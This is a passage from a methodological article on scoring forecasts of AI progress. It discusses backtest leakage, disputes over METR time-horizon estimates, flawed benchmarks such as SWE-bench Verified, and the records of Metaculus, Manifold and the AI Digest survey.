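A rule that drops models because of their results is worse. When Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to METR's data in October 2026, they followed METR's practice and left out models with horizons above 16 hours. This is sensible for fitting, but an evaluator who did the same when scoring forecasts would throw away the outcomes that a forecaster of rapid growth had predicted. The evaluator would do better to ask a question that these models' results can still resolve, such as whether METR's estimate will be above 16 hours.

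The analyst's own choices are harder to check. Every row of the table of odds uses a defensible method, so an analyst who already knew the results could choose the row with the winner they preferred. The prequential principle doesn't prevent this, because it takes the forecasts as given. Dawid's slides have a separate rule for this, "no peeping", which requires the forecaster to issue each forecast before anyone observes the result.

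With METR's data, the forecaster should also record how long before the result's publication each forecast was made. METR published Opus 4.5's horizon on 19 December 2025, 25 days after the model's release. A forecast made on 18 December still comes before the result, but the forecaster could have looked up the model's scores on other tests, so comparing it with a forecast made in March would be unfair.

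### Advance forecasts and backtests

Waiting for results takes years, so analysts often run a *backtest*, in which they make forecasts for past dates using only the data available at those dates. The worked example is a backtest, since nobody published its distributions in March 2025.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined what goes wrong when backtesting language models that make forecasts. Much of what they found also applies to people forecasting AI. Their main concern is *leakage*, where information from after the forecast date gets into the test.

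Some leakage is purely logical, because a question's inclusion in a resolved set can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 asking whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor couldn't yet know it. Similarly, if an evaluator in 2026 included "Will METR report a 100-hour horizon before 2030?" in a set of resolved questions, the answer would have to be yes. A backtest built from resolved AI milestones with distant deadlines would therefore overstate the accuracy of anyone who expects rapid progress. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another dataset were trivial for a similar reason.

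Other leaks come through searches. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology still featured prominently, because the search engine's rankings reflected which pages people had looked for during the pandemic. Publishers also change old pages without changing their dates, and some databases replace original figures with revised ones. After the energy company Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, many data repositories no longer showed the original numbers.

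METR's figures have the same problem. The worked example starts from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure in the paper available in March 2025 was 59. Using the older figure changes the odds only from 1.5:1 to 1.6:1. The newer suite changed GPT-5's figure far more, so a backtest that mixed the two suites could give badly wrong results.

A human analyst can also let later information into a forecast through the choice of curve. Malo and colleagues ran a dated check by fitting a trend only to leading models released before February 2025 and comparing its predictions with later models. The fit used only old data, but they chose an exponential in October 2026, when it was already known that growth had not levelled off. They say that the check can't validate the future path. An analyst who had chosen a sigmoid in early 2025 would have failed the check, and analysts seldom publish checks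 they fail.

Kwa and colleagues had found a cleverer way to get unseen data quickly. Their early work covered only models from 2023 and 2024, and the doubling time was about six months, or three using 2024 alone. They concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. They then wrote 66 very short tasks, without looking at how AI systems did on them, to measure models back to GPT-2 in 2019. Without the new tasks, the trend from 2023 to 2025 had a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. This was a real test, since the older models could have been far from the trend line. But it only extended the trend backward, and the growth rate later changed.

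Backtests are therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for confirming them. A curve is probably bad if it does badly even though its author had the benefit of hindsight. Good results may be due to that hindsight, so the author should publish the curve's next forecasts before the results come in.

Luck can also affect the scores of forecasts made in advance. Paleka and colleagues note that the answers to many forecasting questions depend on one underlying event, such as the 2024 American election. A forecaster who assumed that one party would win and answered every question about 2025 accordingly had roughly an even chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of ranking first than an honest forecaster. For questions about AI, the underlying event is often a general speedup or slowdown in progress. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look skilled after a fast year.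 Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new questions, so that one lucky assumption can't determine the whole record.

### What to score alongside

The seven-month trend's total of 2.50 means little by itself. Paleka and colleagues note that absolute scores depend on which questions the evaluator asked, so a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Evaluators can address this by scoring very simple forecasts on the same questions. If an elaborate model of AI progress can't beat them, its extra detail hasn't improved its forecasts, as some panels of experts have found.

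A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat over short periods. METR's page showed GPT-5 as the record holder from 6 August to 19 November 2025. At any time in the first ten weeks of that period, a forecast that the record would be the same a month later would have been exactly right. The seven-month trend would have predicted a rise of about 10%, and the four-month trend about 19%. For such questions, a good forecast puts much of the probability on the current figure and spreads most of the rest above it. The smooth bell curves in the worked example suit a question about the next record-breaking model, but would score badly on questions about the record a month later.

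Over a year or more, "no change" is too easy to beat, and a plain exponential trend becomes the more useful baseline. METR had two such trends in March 2025, and the slower one did much worse by April 2026. The evaluator should therefore publish both, with their spreads, before the first result arrives. Otherwise, an analyst with a complicated new model can pick whichever trend the model happens to beat.

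## When the outcome is itself an estimate

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome and takes the outcome as given. But METR's researchers get a time horizon by fitting a curve to test results, and another curve would give another horizon for the same AI. Most quantities that people forecast about AI need some modelling before anyone can write down a number, though the amount varies a lot:

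| Outcome | How people arrive at it |
|---|---|
| A dated event | Someone checks whether it happened |
| A company's annualized revenue | Someone scales recent sales up to a full year |
| A benchmark score | An evaluator runs an AI on a list of tasks and marks the results |
| A time horizon | An evaluator also times people on the tasks and fits a curve |
| A composite capability index | A statistician puts many benchmarks on one scale |
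| The speed-up of AI research | Someone estimates how fast the work would have gone without AI |

Even a forecast about a dated event can be hard to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed ten forecasts from January. One gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Several AI systems got perfect scores in July, so the outcome was clear. Another gave about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra called the outcome ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit". Cotra also noted that AI tends to do better on tasks that are easy to specify, so a set of cleanly worded questions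 may make progress look faster than it is.

In revenue forecasts, the problem is often the starting figure. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the start of 2025 that included a question on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. AI Digest gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. By the end of 2025 revenue had reached $30.4 billion, which is 6.5 times the first figure but 4.8 times the second.

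The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a score with no natural unit. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosts the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*. If the meaning of the scores changes, the judge may convert them or declare the question ambiguous.

Nobody can observe how fast AI research would have gone without AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) collects several estimates of the speed-up. A METR study found that AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4 times in a survey, and the update uses 2 times. A forecaster who had predicted 1.2 times and another who had predicted 4 times could each cite one of these estimates as evidence that they were right.

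### Benchmarks that changed or lost their value

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from public Python projects. An AI reads an issue's description, changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies tests the AI can't see. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best score was 80.9%.

Some of the remaining failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. An AI that solved every other problem and none of these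 82 would have scored about 84%, so a forecast of 88% was partly a forecast that AI would pass flawed tests.

GPT-5.2 apparently relied on memory to solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had learned of a required parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting the scores.

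OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The flaws could inflate scores as well as lower them, since some tests were so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass.

Scores also depend on who runs the test and how. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the same models scored significantly higher after Epoch upgraded its testing software and token limits in February 2026. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 problems, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

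The AI Digest survey ran into several problems of this kind when its questions resolved:

- **A deleted category.** One question was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from AI persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts.
- **Missing tasks.** RE-Bench has seven machine learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert's solution. The question resolved at 1.13, which was Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of the seven.
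- **A revised score.** The final figure for OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch published its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

The missing RE-Bench tasks matter because each task has a different maximum score. The average maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but for five it could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Forecasters on the matching Manifold market, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, had been asked about "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks". The problem was already visible months earlier, when AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gave an interim score that also covered five tasks and that AI Digest staff had read off a graph by eye.

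OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. A December score therefore came from a different test than the 24.5% score respondents saw when forecasting.

Other starting figures were also unreliable. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the survey gave 35% as the best score on the cybersecurity test Cybench when a US government institute had already measured 45%. For the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the starting figure of about 25% for o3 came from OpenAI's internal tests, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch's. Epoch's own best result for o3 was 18.7%, so AI improved by 22 points on Epoch's tests alone, rather than the roughly 16 points found by comparing Epoch's final figure with OpenAI's starting one.

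### Judging a time horizon by held-out tasks

Nobody can look up an AI's true time horizon. But a statistician can test an estimated horizon by checking whether it predicts the AI's results on tasks that played no part in the estimate. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, did this in 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they define $p_j(t)$ as the probability that AI $j$ succeeds on a random task that takes people time $t$. This success curve falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate $q$ is the task length at which the curve reaches $q$:

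$$\text{th}_q(j) = p_j^{-1}(q)$$

The definition depends on the collection of tasks, because a different collection would produce a different curve.

METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the AI's ability, and $f$ is a spline, a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. All AIs share the same $f$ and $\beta$.

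Their more elaborate version uses item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around $f$, and lets related tasks deviate together. It also accounts for an AI's tendency to get similar results when it repeats a task. If METR's runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight different tasks.

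Nguyen and Fithian compared the models using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been left out once. Keeping each family in one group prevented a model from being fitted to near copies of the tasks it was tested on.

They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the log score and a proper score that depends only on the horizon. For a 50% horizon, the last score deducts half a point for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one. For an 80% horizon, it deducts 0.8 points for each failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for each success on a longer one.

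Suppose one statistician estimates an AI's 50% horizon at one hour and another estimates it at three hours. On a held-out two-hour task, the AI succeeds in five of eight attempts. The one-hour estimate loses 2.5 points for the five successes, and the three-hour estimate loses 1.5 for the three failures. Both would lose the same number of points on a ten-minute task or a ten-hour task, so only tasks with lengths between the two estimates can show which is better. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long, which is not many for this purpose, and METR has very few tasks of the length needed to check the horizons of the leading AIs now.

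Nguyen and Fithian combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks to get 12 measures. Their baseline, a straight-line model in which all AIs share one slope, beat METR's published method on 11 of the 12. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the curves for the strongest AIs nearly coincided.

The improvement came from a nearly flat stretch in $f$ between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and count equally in a score on a logarithmic scale. Some of the new horizons in this range fell outside METR's 95% intervals, so the choice of curve could have changed whether a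 forecast looked good.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the abilities $\alpha_j$, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons they estimated themselves. METR's straight line may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where it is a poor measure of human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

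Cross-validation tests how well a time horizon describes AI performance on METR's tasks. It can't show that those tasks resemble real work or that a forecast of next year's AI is accurate.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

METR also publishes 80% horizons, whose definition is in dispute. Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty. If half of all one-hour tasks are two units of log-odds easier than that and half are two units harder, the AI succeeds on 97% of attempts at the easier ones and 35% at the harder ones. Its success rate on a random one-hour task is then 66%, and it would need shorter tasks to reach 80%. This problem doesn't arise at a success rate of 50%, because the rates on the easier and harder tasks (88% and 12%) still average to 50%.

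Jonas Moss's Bayesian reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calls these the *typical* horizon, for a task of average difficulty, and the *marginal* horizon, for a random task. Moss considers the marginal horizon the useful one in practice, and found it to be roughly ten times shorter. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a METR researcher's reading of Moss's chart:

| AI | Typical | METR's figure | Marginal |
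|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 minutes | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss first argued that METR was publishing typical horizons and so overstating what AI could do at 80% reliability. The METR researcher replied that METR fits each curve to every attempt at every task and never calculates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so hard tasks already flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure wasn't the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal horizon.

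A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss that the marginal definition was correct, but had built a Bayesian model using that definition and got 80% horizons about twice as *long* as METR's. One likely reason for the difference is that many human completion times are researchers' guesses. Moss's model treats errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, which widens the scatter and shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician had defined the horizon using only tasks that people had completed.

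Held-out runs could help settle this. On tasks of 5 to 42 minutes, Opus 4.5 should succeed in fewer than 80% of attempts if Moss's marginal figure is right, and in more than 80% if METR's is. The two sides would still have to agree on whether tasks with guessed times count.

### The limits of METR's tasks

None of METR's roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and when Moss's critics discussed the 30 longest, people had completed only about five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A METR researcher had already written in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstate the precision of METR's time horizons.

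The March 2026 correction shows how sensitive the figures had become. METR's software had a small penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it barely changed the 50% horizons of middling AIs, but lowered those of recent, stronger ones by up to 20%, because there were few long tasks to constrain their curves.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the correction and tries other changes. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

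| Change to METR's method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counting Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks as successes lowers its 50% horizon but almost doubles its 80% horizon. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so including them makes the fitted curve flatter, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

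Errors in human times matter because the longest recorded times are often too high. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. It makes a rough adjustment for these errors by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise. METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere between 0% and 60% in the leading AIs' horizons.

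Dropping the public tasks lowered the horizon mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Treating measurements as versions

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, proposes treating each result as a measurement by a particular version of an instrument:

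$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

The score $Y$ depends on the AI's ability $\theta$, the benchmark $b$ and its version $v$, the testing procedure $p$, the computing budget $r$, the judge or marking method $j$, and random error. A forecaster who plots scores against time without recording the test conditions may mistake a change in the test for a change in AI ability.

Costa checked this with seven AIs that METR had measured on both its original and its newer suite. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, plotting the new horizons against the old on logarithmic scales would give a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so ten doublings on the old suite would correspond to about twelve on the new one. Moving to the new suite would therefore shorten the measured doubling time by 17%. A forecaster who had taken a growth rate from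 the old suite would then look too cautious even if AI had progressed exactly as expected.

Seven AIs are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 AIs measured on both suites. In Costa's non-exhaustive sample of 62 AI systems, METR's newer suite supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend they fit.

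### What a resolvable question must specify

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* shows how much detail a question about a modelled outcome can need. It turns a parameter, the doubling time, into an outcome by specifying how to calculate it from only the AIs that set records over twelve months. Other clauses cover a successor to METR's task suite, AIs that cost more to run than a person would, models that saw the tasks in training, and models that METR tests after the year has ended. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes the final decision.

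A question about a benchmark or a time horizon needs at least these details:

- the exact figure, where it will appear, and when someone will read it
- the version of the test, how many of its tasks must have results, and what to do if the version changes
- which AIs count, and what tools and spending they may use
- who runs the test, with the starting and final figures coming from the same evaluator if possible
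- whether later corrections change the answer
- what happens if the figure is missing or above the range that the test can measure
- who settles disputes

A question about METR's page could then read:

> Will METR's time horizons page show a 50% horizon above 167 hours for any publicly released AI at noon UTC on 31 December 2027? Figures come from the newest task suite on the page and count even if marked unreliable. Later corrections don't count. A lower bound above 167 hours counts as yes. If the page has no figure for any AI released in 2027, the question is void. METR's published text settles any dispute.

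Forecasters answering the question would have to account for METR's choices as well as AI progress. They should also state separately how likely the question is to be void, since that chance can be large. A commenter on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* polled about a dozen METR staff and reported that they gave only about a 60% chance that a question on the time horizon at the end of 2026 would get a clear answer.

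## The record of Metaculus and open surveys on AI questions

In 2019, the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on AI progress at Metaculus, the forecasting site. The tournament had prize money and 111 questions, some of which would take more than six years to resolve. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) scored the site's forecasts on those in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

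The questions were of four types. The first type covered the best score on an AI benchmark by a certain date, and the second covered the number of papers published in a branch of machine learning. The third covered computing power, such as the amount a dollar would buy or the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The fourth covered economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. For each question, Metaculus used a proprietary method to combine its users' distributions into one, and Prieto scored the combined forecast as it stood when the question closed.

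On Metaculus's version of the log score, higher is better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The average in the tournament was 0.701, against 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions with numerical answers. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero. On the other 30%, an even spread would have scored at least as well. Prieto concludes that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

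The comparison with 2.17 is hard to interpret because a score of zero represents a forecast spread evenly over the range the question's author allowed. If a question allows any answer from 0 to 1,000 and everyone knows the answer is near 50, even a rough forecast will score far above zero. The AI questions may have had tighter ranges than the site's other questions, or they may have been harder.

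Prieto also found no sign that forecasts got worse as the gap between closing and resolution grew, but the test could have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the change in score ran from −0.002 to 0.002, presumably per day. Over a year, that allows a change of 0.73 in either direction, which is more than the average score.

### Errors that cancelled out

The tournament forecasts looked unbiased overall because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Prieto noted the percentile at which each result landed in Metaculus's distribution, and across all the questions these percentiles were spread evenly enough to pass a standard statistical test. But Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though by no more than chance could explain.

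When Metaculus forecasts overestimated progress, they tended to be badly wrong. In those cases, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

Prieto considers whether this shows that AI improves faster on tests than it affects the world, but doubts some of the evidence. The fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, not AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Some of the worst forecasts about computing power were probably wrong because graphics chips jumped in price when pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining made them scarce. Most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon afterwards, so the tournament records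 how people forecast AI when few of them had used it.

By 2022, some forecasters were correcting the tendency to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from Hypermind, another forecasting site. Its forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the actual score was 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) checks later forecasts, for June 2023. Steinhardt had made his in July 2022, and the Metaculus crowd's were very similar but predicted slightly faster progress. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Hypermind did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was far above its predicted range, even though its forecasts closed a month later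 than the others.

Hypermind's users may not be entirely to blame. One participant recalled that the site had capped the width of distributions the year before, which would have forced some users to express more certainty than they had. Two benchmarks in one year are also a very small sample.

### How Metaculus did on all its AI questions

In 2023 a critic argued that Metaculus was "near chance" on yes-or-no questions about AI. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who worked at Metaculus, replied with an analysis of every AI question the site had resolved. Metaculus publishes two combined forecasts, the Community Prediction and its proprietary Metaculus Prediction. Lower scores are better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses ranges rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

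| Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25, for always saying 50% |
| 88 numerical questions (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172, for an even spread |

The numerical forecasts were clearly better than their baseline. Mühlbacher and Scoblic defended the yes-or-no forecasts with a simulation. They assumed that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, drew random outcomes from its probabilities, and found that it would still score worse than the observed 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score is compatible with good calibration. But a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little, and always forecasting 50% is a weak baseline because most AI questions resolve "no".

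A harder test uses data from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, where 31.8% of AI markets resolved "yes". Assigning that probability to every market would have given a Brier score of 0.217. If the share on Metaculus was similar, the Community Prediction barely beat this rule, and the Metaculus Prediction beat it by a larger margin of 0.035. The rule has an unfair advantage because nobody knows the share of "yes" answers in advance, but a regular user of the site could have made a decent guess.

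### AI questions on prediction markets

The Manifold figure comes from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026), which covers 4,215 AI markets. Its author measured how much better the market price was than the base rate, the share of markets that resolved "yes":

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than always predicting the base rate $\bar y$. The last column below shows the results converted back into Brier scores.

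| Time of the price | Skill on AI markets | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Three days after opening | 0.165 | 0.18 |
| Halfway to resolution | 0.312 | 0.15 |
| Three days before resolution | 0.637 | 0.08 |

Most of the skill appeared late, after much of the relevant news was known. Early prices on AI markets were less informative than those on American politics, which had a skill of 0.253. Within AI, early skill was 0.305 for markets about ChatGPT, 0.109 for AI safety and 0.089 for competition mathematics. Across all topics on Manifold, early prices on markets that resolved about a year later contained essentially no information beyond the base rate.

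These numbers are provisional. The author had dropped markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and a reader pointed out that nobody could have known either fact when the forecasts were made. The author agreed and planned to take the post down while reworking it. Using the halfway price causes the same problem, since traders don't know when a market will resolve and so can't tell when it is halfway there. The study also leaves out AI markets that haven't resolved yet, including many about the more distant future.

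Real-money markets have far more data, but hardly any of it is categorised as being about AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on the two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, in six categories: sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, technology launches were grouped under "Other", along with celebrity events and memes.

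Le's results show that a forecasting record on one subject may not carry over to another. When a contract on Kalshi cost 75 cents, which people usually read as a 75% chance, the event happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time for weather. Prices also tended to be too close to 50% when resolution was more than a month away. Without a separate analysis, nobody can tell whether a 75-cent contract on AI is more like the political ones or the weather ones.

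### The 2025 AI Digest survey

In a survey more recent than the Metaculus studies, AI Digest asked all 421 participants about the same short list of outcomes for the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited participants through its Twitter account, mailing list and personal contacts. Some may have come because Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt or Peter Wildeford, who all write about AI progress, had shared their own answers.

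The respondents differed from both the general public and typical AI researchers. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes these views as fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

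The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the combined forecast is the median of the respondents' median forecasts. The table compares it with the results. Respondents could also add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Figure shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
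|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
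| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Several of these results depend on disputed scores or starting figures, but the broad pattern holds. The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and much too low on Cybench and revenue. They were more accurate than a forecast of no change on every question except the one on public concern, which respondents expected to quadruple but which rose by less than half. Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a small round number. People who worry a lot about AI probably also overestimated how soon everyone else would start to worry.

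The error in the Cybench forecasts had two likely causes. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, which might attract scrutiny by suggesting that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. Nobody could score the one on persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped that category. On the others, the median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as "yes", which gives the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. OpenAI changed its rating system during the year, and in May AI Digest had expected to call the weapons question ambiguous. Without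 that question, the average would improve to 0.14.

Epoch AI describes the survey as mostly right about benchmarks and mixed on risks and real-world effects. The contrast is partly due to the units. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, which limits the error of a forecaster who expects rapid progress, whereas revenue has no upper limit. On Cybench, the median forecast implied 1.6 successes for every failure, and the best AI had 4.6. Measured by that ratio, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8, a bigger miss than the factor of 1.9 on revenue.

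### Accurate medians and calibrated people

A median forecast can be right when most of the forecasters are wrong. If half of a group is sure a score will be about 20% and the other half is sure it will be about 60%, the median could be 40%. If the score then turned out to be 40%, the group would look very accurate even though every member was wrong.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median from afterwards was about 10 points too high. Only about a third of respondents had answered before the announcement, and pooling the two groups produced a nearly perfect forecast of 40%. With a different mix of early and late answers, the same opinions would have produced a worse forecast. An evaluator who followed Dawid's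 sequential approach would score the two groups separately, because the later group had seen o3's score.

The 80% ranges are a better test of individual forecasters. Summing Epoch AI's figures gives 702 of 906 ranges that contained the answer, or 77%. The share was 81% on the five benchmarks but only 65% on revenue and public concern. It did not track the accuracy of the median on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Nearly a quarter of the ranges excluded the result on FrontierMath, where the median missed by less than a point, compared with only 13% on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by seven points.

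The overall figure of 77% is only tentative evidence of excellent calibration. Only 35% to 40% of those who answered a question gave a valid range, and they may have thought harder about uncertainty than the others. Epoch AI also calculated the shares before the OSWorld result was revised, so that row may now be too favourable. Most importantly, all 906 ranges concern the same seven outcomes. If revenue had grown threefold, as many expected, the same forecasts would have scored better overall.

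Individual rankings are even less reliable. In AI Digest's data, people who expected fast progress on one question usually expected it on most of the others, so a high rank partly reflects having the right general level of optimism for 2025. Cotra, who came third, made a forecast for time horizons a year later that looked too cautious within about two months.

### Carlini's 90% ranges

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, started another open exercise in November 2024. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he complained that people with confident opinions about AI tend to keep them vague. For example, they will say that AI can never reason, but not that it will never beat a human at the board game Go, because someone could refute the second claim.

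The exercise had about 30 questions. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the other half asked for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini offered to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts and tell them how accurate these had been so far.

Ranges like these can reveal overconfidence before any question resolves. Suppose half the respondents give a 90% range of 10 to 20, and the other half give 30 to 40. At least half of them will be wrong, whatever the answer is. This might be bad luck on one question, but if the ranges are well calibrated, about 90% of them should contain the answer across all the questions. That is possible only if, on a typical question, nearly all the ranges have some value in common.

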